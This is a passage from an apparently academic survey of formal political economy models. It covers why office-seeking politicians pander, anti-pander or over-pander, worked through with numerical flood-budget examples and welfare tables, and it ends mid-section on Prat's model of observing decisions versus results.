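In all these versions the excess can go in either direction, because voters begin with no view about whether the budget should rise or fall. *A model of conflict and leadership* (2022) studies a dispute over land, where boldness always means conceding less. Able leaders signal their ability by conceding less land than voters would want from a leader of that ability. Leaders who personally care more about land find this easier, so elections also favour hawks. Voters therefore get hard-line policy both from leaders who are trying to look able and from leaders who want it themselves.

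## Two candidates who both exaggerate

Politicians may exaggerate even when they have no reputation to build. In the two-candidate model of Kartik and colleagues, voters don't doubt the candidates' ability or whether they share voters' interests, but competition for votes is enough to make honest candidates exaggerate.

Suppose two candidates for regional government each receive a confidential estimate from engineers of how much the flood budget should change. They announce platforms at the same time and want only to win. The voter's prior and both signals have precision 1, so each candidate's unbiased policy is half his signal.

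### Why honest platforms fail

Candidate A has a signal of 1.2 and candidate B a signal of 0.6. If both are honest, they propose 0.6 and 0.3. A voter who expects honesty doubles each platform to recover both signals, so she knows more than either candidate. Her best policy is the sum of the signals divided by three, which is 0.6. That is A's platform, so she elects A.

A's platform matches the voter's best policy exactly only by coincidence, but the more extreme of two honest platforms always wins. A candidate weighs one signal against the prior and halves it. The voter weighs two signals against the same prior, so she reduces their average by only a third. The policy she wants is therefore 4/3 of the midpoint between the platforms, which puts it closer to the more extreme one. Kartik and colleagues note that Glaeser and Sunstein, and Roux and Sobel, had already found this effect of Bayes'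 rule in groups that deliberate without strategic motives.

Candidates who foresee this won't stay honest. With a signal of 0.6, B would win with probability 0.37 if he honestly proposed 0.3, 0.66 if he proposed 0.6 (as though his signal had been 1.2), and 0.98 if he proposed 1.5. A candidate with a signal of 0 who honestly proposed no change would be certain to lose. Moving towards the popular policy would only lower a candidate's chances, so candidates are always tempted to anti-pander.

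### The equilibrium platform

A voter who expects exaggeration allows for it. Suppose she believes that each candidate proposes *k* times his signal. She wants a third of the sum of the signals, and the midpoint between the platforms is *k*/2 times that sum. If *k* is below 2/3, the midpoint is too moderate for her and the more extreme candidate wins, so both want to exaggerate more. If *k* is above 2/3, the more moderate candidate wins, and both want to exaggerate less. When *k* is exactly 2/3, the midpoint is always the policy she wants, so she is indifferent and elects each candidate with probability one half. With precisions *a* and *b* for the prior and the signals, the equilibrium is

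platform = *s* × 2*b* / (*a* + 2*b*)

A and B now propose 0.8 and 0.4. The voter wants 0.6, which is 0.2 away from each platform. If B proposed 0.7 instead, the voter would take B's signal to be 1.05 and want a policy of 0.75. That is again halfway between the two platforms, so B gains nothing by moving.

Each candidate proposes two thirds of his signal, which is the policy the voter would want if both candidates had received that same signal. He therefore acts as if his rival's engineers had confirmed his estimate, although he expects the rival's signal to be only half as large as his own. The platforms are 0.75 apart on average, compared with 0.56 if both candidates were honest. An observer could mistake the wider gap for ideological disagreement, although neither candidate has an ideology.

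Candidates with worse information exaggerate proportionally more. When the signals' precision is 3, the equilibrium platform is 0.86 times the signal, compared with 0.75 for an unbiased platform. When the precision is 0.25, the equilibrium platform is 0.33 times the signal, compared with 0.2 for an unbiased one.

When one candidate is much better informed, the other panders. Suppose A's signal has precision 3 and B's has precision 1. In the corresponding equilibrium, A proposes 1.2 times his signal, which exceeds even his engineers' raw estimate, and B proposes 0.4 times his, less than the 0.5 that would be unbiased. Both candidates anti-pander only if the gap between their precisions is smaller than the precision of the prior.

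A weakness of this equilibrium is that each candidate wins half the time whatever he proposes, so he has no positive reason to choose two thirds of his signal rather than some other share. Kartik and colleagues show that this is the only symmetric equilibrium in which platforms vary continuously with signals and fully reveal them, but the model also has other kinds of equilibria. The model therefore shows that competition for office can produce anti-pandering, but not that it always will.

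### What voters get

Voter welfare here is minus the expected squared distance between policy and the state, so higher numbers are better.

| Behaviour | Equilibrium? | Voter welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates ignore their signals and propose 0 | yes | −1 |
| Both anti-pander, proposing two thirds of their signals | yes | −0.56 |
| One candidate is honest and always wins | yes | −0.50 |
| Both are honest and the voter elects the more extreme | no | −0.41 |
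| Both pander by the best amount and the voter elects the more extreme | no | −0.39 |
| Policy makes full use of both signals | no | −0.33 |

Anti-pandering is much better for the voter than full pandering, because platforms respond to information. But it is slightly worse than a single honest candidate. Although the voter learns both signals exactly and knows which policy she wants, she can choose only between two platforms that are equally far from it.

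The welfare loss is larger when the candidates' precisions differ. With precisions of 3 and 1, welfare is −0.52 in the equilibrium where A exaggerates and B panders, compared with −0.25 if A were honest and the voter always elected him.

In the equilibrium where one honest candidate always wins, the other can ignore his signal and propose 0. He can also propose his raw signal, which is so large an exaggeration that the voter never prefers his platform, even though she learns from it. If he does this, every pair of platforms can occur, so Bayes' rule always determines the voter's beliefs, and the result does not depend on how she would interpret an unexpected platform. The election is still odd, because everyone knows the winner before the campaign starts. For this reason, Loertscher's *Information Transmission in Electoral Competition* (2008), which studies a related model of two parties,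 sets aside equilibria that depend on the parties' labels.

### Why some pandering would help

Honest candidates would give the voter a payoff of −0.41, more than she gets in any equilibrium, because she could use both signals to choose between them. She would do better still if both candidates pandered a little. The reason is a winner's curse, named after the bidder who wins an auction because he overestimated the prize's value.

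When the more extreme candidate wins, his victory is evidence that his rival's signal was more moderate. Candidate A, with a signal of 1.2, expects B's signal to be 0.6. But A wins only when B's signal lies between −1.2 and 1.2, and in those cases he expects it to be 0.17. His best policy for those cases is (1.2 + 0.17)/3, or 0.46, rather than his honest policy of 0.6.

If both candidates moderate their platforms in this way, the more extreme one still wins, and welfare rises to −0.39. This gain is an average over all the rivals A might face. When B's signal is 0.6, for example, the voter would have been better off with a platform of 0.6 than with one of 0.46. Kartik and colleagues prove that this strategy is the best for voters among those where the candidate with the more extreme signal wins, and they conjecture that no other strategy does better.

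Voters would benefit from pandering here, but they don't get that benefit in any equilibrium. As long as the more extreme platform wins, an office-seeking candidate who has moderated his platform would rather exaggerate it.

### Why no equilibrium uses both signals

The limit on what elections can achieve follows from a general theorem about zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Once the voter's strategy is fixed, the candidates play such a game. Their signals matter to the voter but don't directly affect the candidates' payoffs, which depend only on the two platforms.

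Suppose that each candidate wins half the time in equilibrium. A candidate could ignore his signal and choose a platform at random, picking each as often as he does overall. This guarantees him at least a one-half chance of winning, because otherwise his rival could exploit him. His chance of winning is therefore at least one half after any signal, and since it averages one half across signals, it must be exactly one half after each. Every platform he uses must then win with probability one half, whichever signal he has.

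The next step depends on a statistical condition called completeness. Suppose signals are either high or low. A candidate with a high signal thinks his rival's is high with probability 0.6, and a candidate with a low signal thinks so with probability 0.4. Let *g* be the extra chance of winning that some platform has against a rival with a high signal, and *h* the extra chance against one with a low signal. The first step requires 0.6*g* + 0.4*h* = 0 and 0.4*g* + 0.6*h* = 0, so *g* and *h* must both be zero. Completeness means, more generally, that if gains and losses across the rival's signals average to zero for every signal a candidate might have, they must all be zero.

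Finally, if the rival uses one platform for each signal, a candidate whose chances do not vary with the rival's signal has the same chances against every platform. Either one candidate always wins, or each wins with a fixed probability regardless of what they propose. In the second case, the voter must always be indifferent between them. Her welfare is then the same as if she had always elected one particular candidate, and it can't exceed what that candidate could achieve by using his own signal honestly. In the example, her welfare is therefore at most −0.50.

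Normal signals and many other standard kinds of signal that depend on a common state satisfy completeness, but independent signals do not. If both candidates in the two-signal example think the rival's signal is high with probability 0.5, then *g* = 0.5 and *h* = −0.5 satisfy the first step, and the argument cannot go further.

Kartik and colleagues give a counterexample with four policies. Each candidate independently receives a number from 1 to 4 and proposes the policy with that number. The right policy depends on both numbers and always matches at least one of them. The voter elects whichever candidate proposes the right policy, and the cases are arranged so that every number wins half the time. Neither candidate can gain by lying, and the voter always gets the right policy. If she relied on the better candidate alone, she would get it only 69% of the time.

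The completeness condition is reasonable if both candidates have estimates of the same river. It is less obviously reasonable if one knows about rainfall and the other about the state of the levees, since the two may be unrelated. Correlation between the candidates' signals doesn't guarantee completeness. Kartik and colleagues construct a case where it fails even though each candidate thinks his rival's signal will most likely match his own.

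The theorem holds for any voter strategy, so the voter cannot exceed the limit by committing in advance to a rule for choosing between platforms. The voter may do better if B announces his platform after seeing A's. There can then be an equilibrium in which A's platform reveals his signal, B proposes the best policy given both signals, and the voter always elects B. Welfare in this equilibrium is −0.33. But it requires A to reveal his signal even though he will lose, and welfare in other equilibria of the same game is at most −0.50.

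The limit of −0.50 also depends on the assumption that winners keep their promises. Kartik and colleagues cite a review by Pétry and Collette that found politicians have kept around 67% of campaign promises. If winners follow their platforms only some of the time, the voter is still as well off as if she always elected the same candidate, but her highest possible welfare changes.

### Two policies or two states

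Candidates who differ from these in only a few ways pander instead. In *Hiding Information in Electoral Competition* (Lagerlöf and Heidhues, 2002), two office-seeking candidates also have private signals and must win over a single voter. The choice is whether to build a bridge, which the voter wants only if its costs will be modest.

Suppose the voter thinks there is a 60% chance that the bridge will be too expensive, and each candidate's signal is right 80% of the time. If both candidates follow their signals and disagree, the signals cancel out, so the voter relies on her prior and elects the candidate who opposes the bridge. A candidate whose signal favours the bridge thinks that his rival has the same signal with probability 0.64. If he proposes the bridge, he ties with such a rival and loses to a rival with the opposite signal, so he wins with probability 0.32. If he opposes it, he wins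 with probability 0.82, so he panders by opposing the bridge despite his signal.

Lagerlöf and Heidhues find that information is harder to transmit when the candidates' signals are less correlated or less accurate, and when the prior is stronger. Strengthening a weak prior lowers welfare. Voters who know a little more can end up worse off, because candidates have more reason to tell them what they already believe.

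The limit on welfare applies here too. If both candidates oppose the bridge regardless of their signals, the decision is right 60% of the time, and if one honest candidate always wins, it is right 80% of the time. Using both signals fully would make it right 83% of the time, but no equilibrium achieves this.

The lack of bolder policies does not fully explain the pandering in this model, since Loertscher's model has a continuous range of policies and still often produces pandering. Suppose the river is either dangerous or safe, and the voter wants flood spending, on a scale from 0 to 1, to equal the probability that it is dangerous. Her prior is 0.4, and signals are again right 80% of the time. If each candidate proposes the best policy given that both had his signal, as in the equilibrium of Kartik and colleagues, the platforms are 0.04 after a "safe" signal and 0.91 after a "dangerous"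 one. When the signals disagree, the voter wants 0.4, which is closer to 0.04 than to 0.91, so a candidate with a "dangerous" signal would do better to propose 0.04.

Lowering the bold platform to 0.76 would make the voter indifferent, but a candidate with a "dangerous" signal could then propose 0.91. Loertscher argues that the voter should believe him, because only someone who thinks his rival probably has the same signal would take that risk. The candidate would beat a rival who also had a "dangerous" signal, winning with probability 0.64 instead of 0.5. Apart from coincidences, the only equilibrium that survives is for both candidates to propose 0.4 whatever their signals. This result relies on Loertscher's restriction on what voters may infer from an unexpected platform. Without it, the model has a continuum of equilibria that reveal the signals.

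In Loertscher's model, platforms can reveal the candidates' signals if the prior is more reliable than the signals, but even then one candidate panders. If the prior probability that the river is dangerous is 0.1, the candidate with a "safe" signal proposes 0.03, which is his best estimate. The candidate with a "dangerous" signal proposes 0.17, although his best estimate is 0.31. Equilibria that reveal signals become rarer as the signals become more accurate, so voters may prefer less informed parties. In the normal model, by contrast, better signals bring platforms closer to the unbiased policy.

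The difference comes from how the voter combines evidence. In the normal model, her best policy is a fixed multiple of the sum of the signals, so the platforms that suit two matching signals always average to the policy she wants when the signals differ. With two states, Bayes' rule does not give this linear relationship, and one platform is usually closer to what she wants.

Kartik and colleagues extend their equilibrium to a family of distributions in which the voter's estimate is a weighted average of the prior and the signals, including some cases with only two possible signals. Suppose the unknown quantity is the yearly chance of a flood, which voters initially put at 0.25, and each candidate privately learns whether a flood occurred in one randomly chosen year. For one such prior, honest candidates would propose 0.4 after a flood and 0.2 after none. In equilibrium they propose 0.5 and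 0.17, so they anti-pander. The result depends on whether there is a range of possible states and whether evidence about them combines as a weighted average.

### Voters who cling to what they believe

All these models assume that voters follow Bayes' rule. In *Confirmation bias and signaling in Downsian elections*, Millner, Ollivier and Simon (2020) consider a voter who gives too little weight to evidence against her prior, and find that this bias can make the election work better.

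The 2017 version by Millner and colleagues has three possible states, −1, 0 and 1, with 0 the most likely, and each candidate receives a signal with one of the same three values. In their numerical example, a candidate with a signal of 1 has an honest estimate of 0.25. If his rival has a signal of 0, the voter wants 0.2, so the rival loses if both propose their honest estimates. In equilibrium, a candidate with a signal of 1 proposes 0.4 rather than 0.25.

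A biased voter moves only part of the way from her prior to the Bayesian estimate, unless both signals confirm what she expected. Her partial updating gives candidates less reason to exaggerate. If she closes 62.5% of the distance, the equilibrium platform falls to 0.25, the honest estimate. This is the best level of bias for voters, and any bias less than twice as strong is better than none. Each candidate still wins half the time, so biased voters do at best as well as they would with a single honest candidate. Kartik and colleagues found the same limit for rational voters.

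Millner and colleagues also find that every observer, even a biased one, would want voters to be more biased than the observer is. They contrast their result with work by Lockwood, who adds confirmation bias to Maskin and Tirole's model of an official whose preferences may differ from voters'. In Lockwood's model, a moderate bias also helps voters, but by reducing pandering.

### Candidates who care about policy

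Candidates who want only to win have no use for each other's information, but candidates who also care about what happens after the election do. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* (2021), Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb model two experts with known biases who each propose an action to someone who must choose one of them. They apply the model to elections.

Suppose both candidates want a flood budget 0.5 higher than the voter does, their signals have noise of variance 1, and they gain nothing from holding office. The voter has no prior view. She expects inflated proposals, so she elects whoever proposes less. The winner therefore learns that his rival's signal was higher than his own, so the state is probably higher than his own signal, by 0.56 on average. Each candidate allows for this in advance by proposing his signal plus 1.06, about twice his bias.

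The voter still gains from having two candidates. The lower of the two signals is on average 0.56 below the state, which cancels the extra exaggeration, so policy is too high by only the original 0.5. The lower signal is also less noisy than a single candidate's signal. The voter's expected loss is 0.93, compared with 1.25 with one candidate. This exaggeration is neither pandering nor anti-pandering, because the voter has no prior and so no policy is popular to begin with. Candidates add the same amount whether their signals are high or low.

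The outcome can improve further if candidates value holding office, because each then has a reason to lower his platform in order to win. In the example, an office benefit of about 1.8 removes the average excess and reduces the voter's loss to 0.68. A larger benefit pushes policy too low. Ambrus and colleagues conclude that a little office-seeking can benefit voters but a lot can harm them.

They also find that voters do better with two candidates who have the same bias than with two whose biases are equal and opposite. Opposite biases partly cancel, but voters then usually elect the candidate with the lower bias and make little use of the other's information.

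The limit found by Kartik and colleagues therefore depends on candidates caring almost entirely about winning office. They show that the limit still holds approximately when candidates care slightly about policy and have small biases, at least for equilibria in which higher signals never lead to lower platforms and platforms do not rise too fast with signals. A second candidate's information becomes useful to voters when both candidates care strongly about policy and want roughly what voters want.

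## Over-pandering: going further than voters want to prove one's loyalty

Over-pandering can arise when voters doubt whose side a politician is on, a possibility the two-candidate model leaves out. She may try to reassure them with a policy that even her own supporters find too extreme. The best-known account is *A Political Theory of Populism* (2013), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin.

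### Proving independence from the rich

In a simple model, policies lie on a line from left to right. The median voter wants a policy of 0, and a rich minority wants 1. Half of politicians are honest and also want 0. The rest serve the rich, out of conviction or for money, and want 1. An incumbent serves one term and then faces a challenger from the same pool. Each person's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from the policy they want.

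Voters know which policy is best for them, so politicians have no private information about the state. Voters doubt only the incumbent's loyalty, and they learn what she did from imprecise news, which the model represents as her policy plus random noise. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 1.

In the second term every politician does what she wants, so voters try to keep the honest ones. If politicians also did what they wanted in the first term, voters would re-elect anyone whose reported policy was below 0.5. An honest politician would then win 69% of the time and a pro-elite one 31%. But an honest politician who moved 0.1 to the left would lose only 0.01 in policy and raise her chance of re-election by about 3 percentage points. If a second term is worth 2 to her, that increase is worth about 0.07, so she moves. The pro-elite politician has the same reason to move left, from 1 towards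 the centre.

Voters expect this and demand a more left-wing report. The shift stops growing when a further step costs as much as it gains:

shift to the left = ½ × value of a second term × height of the noise curve at half the gap between the two types' policies

If the office benefit is 1.5, a second term is worth 2, because each type also expects to lose 0.5 from the policy of a random successor. The shift is then ½ × 2 × 0.35 = 0.35. Honest politicians choose −0.35, a policy that neither they nor the median voter wants, and pro-elite politicians choose 0.65. Honest politicians still have a 69% chance of re-election and pro-elite politicians a 31% chance. An honest politician who returned to 0 would lower her chance to 56%.

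Voters would have preferred a policy of 0, but by the election the first-term policy is in the past. They are choosing who will govern next, and a left-wing report is still evidence that the incumbent doesn't serve the rich.

| Office benefit | Honest politician's policy | Pro-elite politician's policy | Voters' average first-term loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No election | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
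| 4.5 | −0.88 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 7.5 | −1.41 | −0.41 | 1.07 |

A moderate desire for re-election helps voters, because the gain from pulling pro-elite politicians towards the centre outweighs the harm to policy under honest ones. A strong desire for re-election harms voters. In the last row, even politicians who serve the rich govern to the left of the median voter, so the rich do worse in the first term than they would if no politician could ever serve them.

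Acemoglu and colleagues find that the bias also grows when voters think more politicians are corrupt, because an honest politician's successor is then more likely to be corrupt. In the example, if 80% of politicians serve the rich, honest ones choose −0.39. The bias also grows when the policy the rich prefer is further from the median voter's. Moving it from 1 to 2 shifts the honest politicians' choice to −0.42, although in this example the effect reverses once the distance exceeds about 2.2, because voters can then tell the two types apart even from blurred reports. The bias is largest when reports have an intermediate amount of noise, because a small shift in policy changes few votes when reports are very clear, and voters barely notice it when reports are very poor.

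In Kellogg Insight's *A Populist Paradox*, Egorov says the model was built to explain populist leaders in Latin America and might also explain the resilience of Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe and Vladimir Putin in Russia. The case for Mugabe and Putin is weaker because the argument depends on voters being able to remove the leader. Even in Latin America, a leader who sincerely wanted policies to the left of the median voter would be hard to distinguish from an honest moderate who adopted them to prove loyalty to voters.

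### When even disloyal politicians go too far

In *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, a paper about campaign promises, Kartik and Van Weelden (2017) study an officeholder who learns the state of the world and chooses between two policies, while voters see only the choice. They call it over-pandering when reputation matters so much that even noncongruent politicians, whose preferences differ from voters', go further than voters want, and they compare this to the populist bias. Kartik and colleagues cite this work alongside the theory of populism as an example of over-pandering.

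Suppose the flood budget can either stay as it is or go up by 2. The state is the ideal increase, which follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, so it is never negative and small values are more common than large ones. Voters gain from the increase whenever the ideal is above 1. Half of politicians share the voters' preferences. The other half have friends among the contractors and want to spend 0.5 more than voters do, so left to themselves they would raise the budget whenever the ideal is above 0.5.

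If everyone chose honestly, congruent politicians would keep the budget unchanged 39% of the time and noncongruent ones 22%. Keeping it unchanged would then raise an officeholder's reputation for congruence from 0.5 to 0.64, and increasing it would lower her reputation to 0.44. Both types therefore refuse some increases they believe in. In the table, the weight on reputation is the squared error a politician would accept to move her reputation from 0 to 1. The last column is voters' expected loss minus what it would be under an officeholder who always did what they wanted.

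| Weight on reputation | Congruent politicians raise the budget if the ideal is above | Noncongruent politicians raise it if the ideal is above | Voters' avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 2.05 | 1.55 | 0.32 |

With a weight of 10, the noncongruent politician's distortion brings her closer to what voters want, and this gain is larger than the loss from the congruent politician's mistakes. With a weight of 40, both types refuse increases that voters need, but the noncongruent politician serves voters better than the congruent one because her taste for spending offsets part of the distortion.

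This example also shows that over-pandering and anti-pandering can push politicians toward the same policy. Going by the prior alone, voters would raise the budget, since the average ideal increase is 2. "Raise" is therefore the popular policy, and politicians distort away from it to look loyal. If the average were 0.8, "keep" would be the popular policy and the same behaviour would count as pandering. Kartik and Van Weelden remark that their analysis depends on which choice a congruent politician is more likely to make, not on which policy voters favour beforehand.

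### Why a known opponent can be the better choice

A politician whom voters know to be noncongruent has no reputation to protect, because no choice of hers will change their minds. She raises the budget whenever the ideal is above 0.5, and the avoidable loss is 0.18. When voters are unsure of a politician's loyalty, the loss is smaller than this at a weight of 10 but rises to 0.32 at a weight of 40. Kartik and Van Weelden sum this up by saying that a known devil can be better than an unknown angel. The result holds only if voters prefer the noncongruent politician's free choice to a policy that never responds to the facts. It therefore fails in Maskin and Tirole's model, where a noncongruent official left to herself always does the opposite of what voters want.

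Their main illustration is Richard Nixon's opening to China. Voters knew Nixon was an anti-communist, while a more moderate president might have avoided the trip for fear of looking soft on communism. They also mention Russ Feingold, a senator voters knew was very liberal. In 2001 he cast the Senate's only vote against the Patriot Act, in line with his views, but he had also been the only Democrat to vote against dismissing the impeachment case against Bill Clinton. Both cases were chosen because they fit the theory, so they are weak evidence for it.

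Candidates can benefit from being known opponents, so they have a reason to admit disagreement even though campaign statements aren't binding and lying carries no direct penalty. In the example with a weight of 40, suppose that every congruent candidate claims to share voters' views, and that noncongruent candidates make the same claim 18% of the time and otherwise admit disagreement. A candidate who claims agreement is then congruent with probability 0.845. She will distort policy just enough that voters expect a loss of 0.18 from her, the same as from a candidate who admits disagreement, so they are willing to elect either. To make admitting disagreement worthwhile, voters must favor the candidate who does so when the two candidates' statements differ, electing her more than half the time. Kartik and Van Weelden show that such an equilibrium exists when reputation matters enough and voters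 are not already confident that candidates are congruent.

Campaigns of this kind cut the loss from 0.32 to 0.18 here, but they can also do harm when voters start out fairly sure that candidates are noncongruent. In that case, a candidate who has persuaded voters of her loyalty may distort policy more than an officeholder of uncertain loyalty, who distorts it only a little.

In the companion paper, *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, Kartik and Van Weelden (2018) study politicians who can serve at most two terms and so have a reputation to build only in the first. If the wish for re-election distorts policy, voters expect better decisions from a second-term incumbent than from a newcomer, and incumbents have an advantage. If it mainly reduces corruption or laziness, newcomers govern better and incumbents have a disadvantage. Kartik and Van Weelden suggest that this may be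 why studies find an incumbency advantage in the United States, Canada and Western Europe but a disadvantage in India, Brazil, Zambia and Eastern Europe. The comparison is loose because, as they note, incumbency effects are harder to estimate where politicians often switch parties or retire, and one study that tried to correct for this found no effect in Brazil or India.

### Divisive issues

Voters have most reason to doubt a politician's loyalty on questions that divide the electorate. Morelli and Van Weelden (2011), in *Ideology and Information in Policymaking*, assume that the facts sometimes make one policy best for everyone, and that otherwise voters disagree because their values differ. In the model, politicians know the facts, and their values are split in the same proportions as those of voters.

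Suppose there is a 10% chance that the facts favour the policy the majority expects to dislike, and an equal chance that they favour the other. If politicians act honestly and 95% of people belong to the majority, a politician who chooses the unpopular policy sees her reputation for sharing the majority's values fall from 0.95 to 0.68. If the majority is only 60%, it falls from 0.60 to 0.14. Voters conclude that she probably had information favouring the policy when the majority is 95%, but that she probably holds the minority's values when it is 60%. If both chances are 30% instead of 10%, her reputation with the 60% majority falls only to 0.39.

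Morelli and Van Weelden therefore expect more pandering on abortion or same-sex marriage than on monetary policy. The effect weakens when the electorate is nearly evenly split, because a replacement would be almost as likely to disagree with the majority. They also find that better-informed voters can end up worse off, because they give less benefit of the doubt to a politician who knows little that they don't. In a 2012 presentation of the paper, they give McCarthyism as an example of a policy biased against a minority.

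With only two policies, that model produces ordinary pandering. Over-pandering reappears when politicians choose how to spend their time. In Ash, Morelli and Van Weelden's *Elections and Divisiveness*, they divide it between a problem that everyone wants solved and a divisive issue that everyone thinks is less important. Say a politician gains 0.6 from spending all her time on the shared problem and solving it. If she instead spends it all on securing the majority's position on the divisive issue, she gains 0.4 if she belongs to the majority and loses 0.4 if she doesn't. Switching completely therefore lowers a majority politician's payoff by 0.2 and a minority politician's by 1. If being thought loyal rather than disloyal is worth 0.5, majority politicians can prove their loyalty by moving half their time to the divisive issue, which lowers their payoff by 0.1 but would lower a minority politician's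 by 0.5.

If re-election matters much more than this, all politicians spend as much time as possible on the divisive issue, so voters learn nothing about any of them. The politicians take the position the majority wants, but they give the issue more time than even the majority would like. Ash and colleagues call this "posturing", a word Bils uses differently.

### How to tell loyalty from knowledge

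A governor raises the flood budget by more than residents want. She may be trying to disprove voters' suspicion that she serves large taxpayers who want less flood spending, or she may want voters to think she has read alarming reports. We can't tell which from the increase alone, but we might from her behaviour over many decisions.

The table compares two governors. The first makes the same 0.35 shift as in the populism example, away from the interest that voters fear. The second exaggerates as Prendergast and Stole's manager does when the weight on reputation is 10.

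| Best change given her evidence | Governor who wants to look loyal | Governor who wants to look informed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.65 | −1.59 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.59 |

A governor who wants to look loyal errs in the same direction whatever the evidence, while one who wants to look informed exaggerates whatever the evidence favours. The two are hard to distinguish after alarming reports, but easier to tell apart when the evidence calls for a cut. An observer would need to see the confidential reports as well as the decisions, and would need enough cuts to compare with the increases. A large change when the evidence calls for none is a weaker clue, because the manager in Prendergast and Stole's model would not make one but the uninformed incumbents who posture in Bils's model do. Those incumbents make changes in both directions, though, whereas a governor who wants to look loyal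 always makes them in the same direction.

Which politicians overshoot is another clue to their motive. The populism theory predicts more overshooting from a wealthy candidate who claims to be on the workers' side than from a former union leader whose sympathies nobody doubts, because the union leader has little need to prove loyalty. If politicians overshoot to look informed, overshooting should depend instead on how much voters doubt their competence.

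Disclosure could make the two motives easier to tell apart. Publishing a governor's donors and past dealings would reduce over-pandering but not the wish to look informed. Publishing the engineers' estimate would do the reverse, since voters could then see what the evidence required. In the populism model, politicians overshoot even though voters already know which policy is best for them. Polls could also help by asking whether a bold policy made voters think the governor was on their side or knew what she was doing. Polarisation is a poor clue to the motive because it can enlarge both distortions. Bils's threshold also rises as the candidates' aims move apart.

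Earl Warren's loyalty oath fits the motive of proving loyalty. His opponent had alleged Communist influence, the oath answered that charge directly, and the case for it did not depend on facts that only the governor knew. Whether it was over-pandering or ordinary pandering depends on whether Californians wanted a measure that strong. Reagan's invasion of Grenada more plausibly reflects a wish to look informed or decisive, because few voters doubted his anti-communism and the case for invading rested partly on intelligence they could not see. The public record does not show what either politician would have done without an election ahead.

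### When voters doubt both

Voters may want to know both whether a governor is able and whether they are loyal. Suppose governors are either able or weak, like the managers in Prendergast and Stole's example, and their honest estimates have variances of 0.8 and 0.5 respectively. Suppose also that some governors of each kind are disloyal and want a budget 1 lower than their estimate warrants. The table gives the probability that a governor is both able and loyal, if voters expect all governors to choose honestly.

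| Change in the budget | No governor is disloyal | 5% are disloyal | 50% are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| −2 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

When a governor raises the budget, the motives to look informed and to look loyal reinforce each other. If half of governors are disloyal, raising the budget by 1 instead of leaving it alone improves her reputation by 0.18, compared with 0.09 when nobody doubts her loyalty. The motives conflict when she cuts the budget, because a bold cut still suggests knowledge but also suggests that she serves the large taxpayers. If 5% of governors are disloyal, the motives cancel out at a cut of about 1.8. She gains by exaggerating when her evidence supports a smaller cut than that, and by holding back when it supports a larger one.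 If 50% are disloyal, every cut harms her reputation, so she would understate them all. The same governor would then anti-pander after alarming reports and pander after reassuring ones.

These incentives arise when voters expect governors to act honestly, and in equilibrium voters would allow for the distortions. Still, the incentives suggest that bold moves against the suspected interest are easy to make and are weak evidence of competence, since governors have two reasons to make them. Bold moves in favour of that interest are open mainly to politicians whose loyalty is beyond doubt. Nixon's trip to China can also be read this way, since voters who were sure he was no friend of communism could take the visit as a sign that he knew something they did not.

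## How revealed results, courts and limits on power change the incentive

Politicians in these models distort policy because voters judge them without knowing what the politicians knew. Voters might do better if they learned more before the election, or if a court, a rival or a legal limit could stop a bad decision. Both remedies can backfire, and a remedy that reduces pandering may do little about anti-pandering or even encourage it.

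### When the truth comes out before the election

In Bils's crisis model, an office benefit of 4.5 leads voters to demand a change of at least 2 in the flood budget, up or down, before they re-elect an incumbent. In an extension of *Overreacting and Posturing*, voters learn the state before the election with probability *r*. The threshold *T* is still the change that leaves an uninformed incumbent indifferent between bluffing and leaving the budget alone:

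*T*² = [1 − *r* + *r* × P(state is between 0 and *T*)] × (*B* − *qV*)

The last term is the value of reelection to her, which is 4 here. The expression in square brackets is the chance that a bluff works. An uninformed incumbent who raises the budget by *T* wins if the state stays hidden. She also wins if it is revealed to be between 0 and *T*, because an informed incumbent would have raised the budget by *T* in that case too. Voters who learn how fast the river was rising can tell that she was guessing only if the right change was larger than *T* or in the other direction. With an even chance of revelation and a standard normal state, the bluff works 73% of the time, and the threshold falls only from 2 to about 1.7.

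An informed incumbent who knows that the budget should hardly change can now choose the right policy and hope that the truth comes out in time. In the example, she prefers this to jumping to the threshold if the right change is smaller than about 0.1. Bils's equation assumes that every informed incumbent with a mild problem jumps, so it needs a small correction, which lowers the threshold to 1.68. The lower threshold and the extra honesty together cut an informed incumbent's expected first-term loss from 1.80 to about 0.9. If the truth were certain to come out in time, she would have no reason to overreact.

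Revealing results works better against pandering than against anti-pandering. In the evenly matched flood-budget race where low-ability incumbents pandered, a chance of just over one half that voters would learn the result was enough to make incumbents follow their engineers. Their evidence was worth following, so the result was likely to show they were right. An uninformed executive has no such evidence, so a revealed result can only expose her bluff or leave it undetected.

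Results may also arrive too slowly for the election. Gibbs and Shaver (2026), in *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation*, divide a term into two halves. An able politician may develop a sound policy in either half, and that policy may then succeed visibly before the vote. A low-ability politician never develops one, but can launch a useless policy and pass for an able politician whose policy has not yet succeeded. Suppose that an able politician has an even chance of developing a sound policy in each half, and that both types care only about reputation. If a sound policy has a 20% chance of visible success in each half, low-ability politicians launch a useless one 68% of the time. If that chance is 60%, they launch one 42% of the time, and the share of their launches that come in the second half rises from 38% to 56%. A sound policy launched early has more time to succeed, so low-ability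 politicians delay often enough that, by election day, an early policy without visible success looks no worse than a late one.

### Seeing the decision or only its result

Voters can see an official's decision, its result, or both. Prat finds that seeing the decision can harm voters even when they also see the result.

In his example, half of officials are able, but no official knows whether he is able. The world has either changed or stayed the same, with equal probability, and the official must decide which. A weak official's signal is a coin toss. An able official always detects a change, but when nothing has changed, his signal is also a coin toss. If voters see both his decision and the result, and expect him to be honest, his reputation is as follows.

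| Decision | Reputation if right | Reputation if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act as if the world has changed | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Act as if nothing has changed | 0.50 | 0 |

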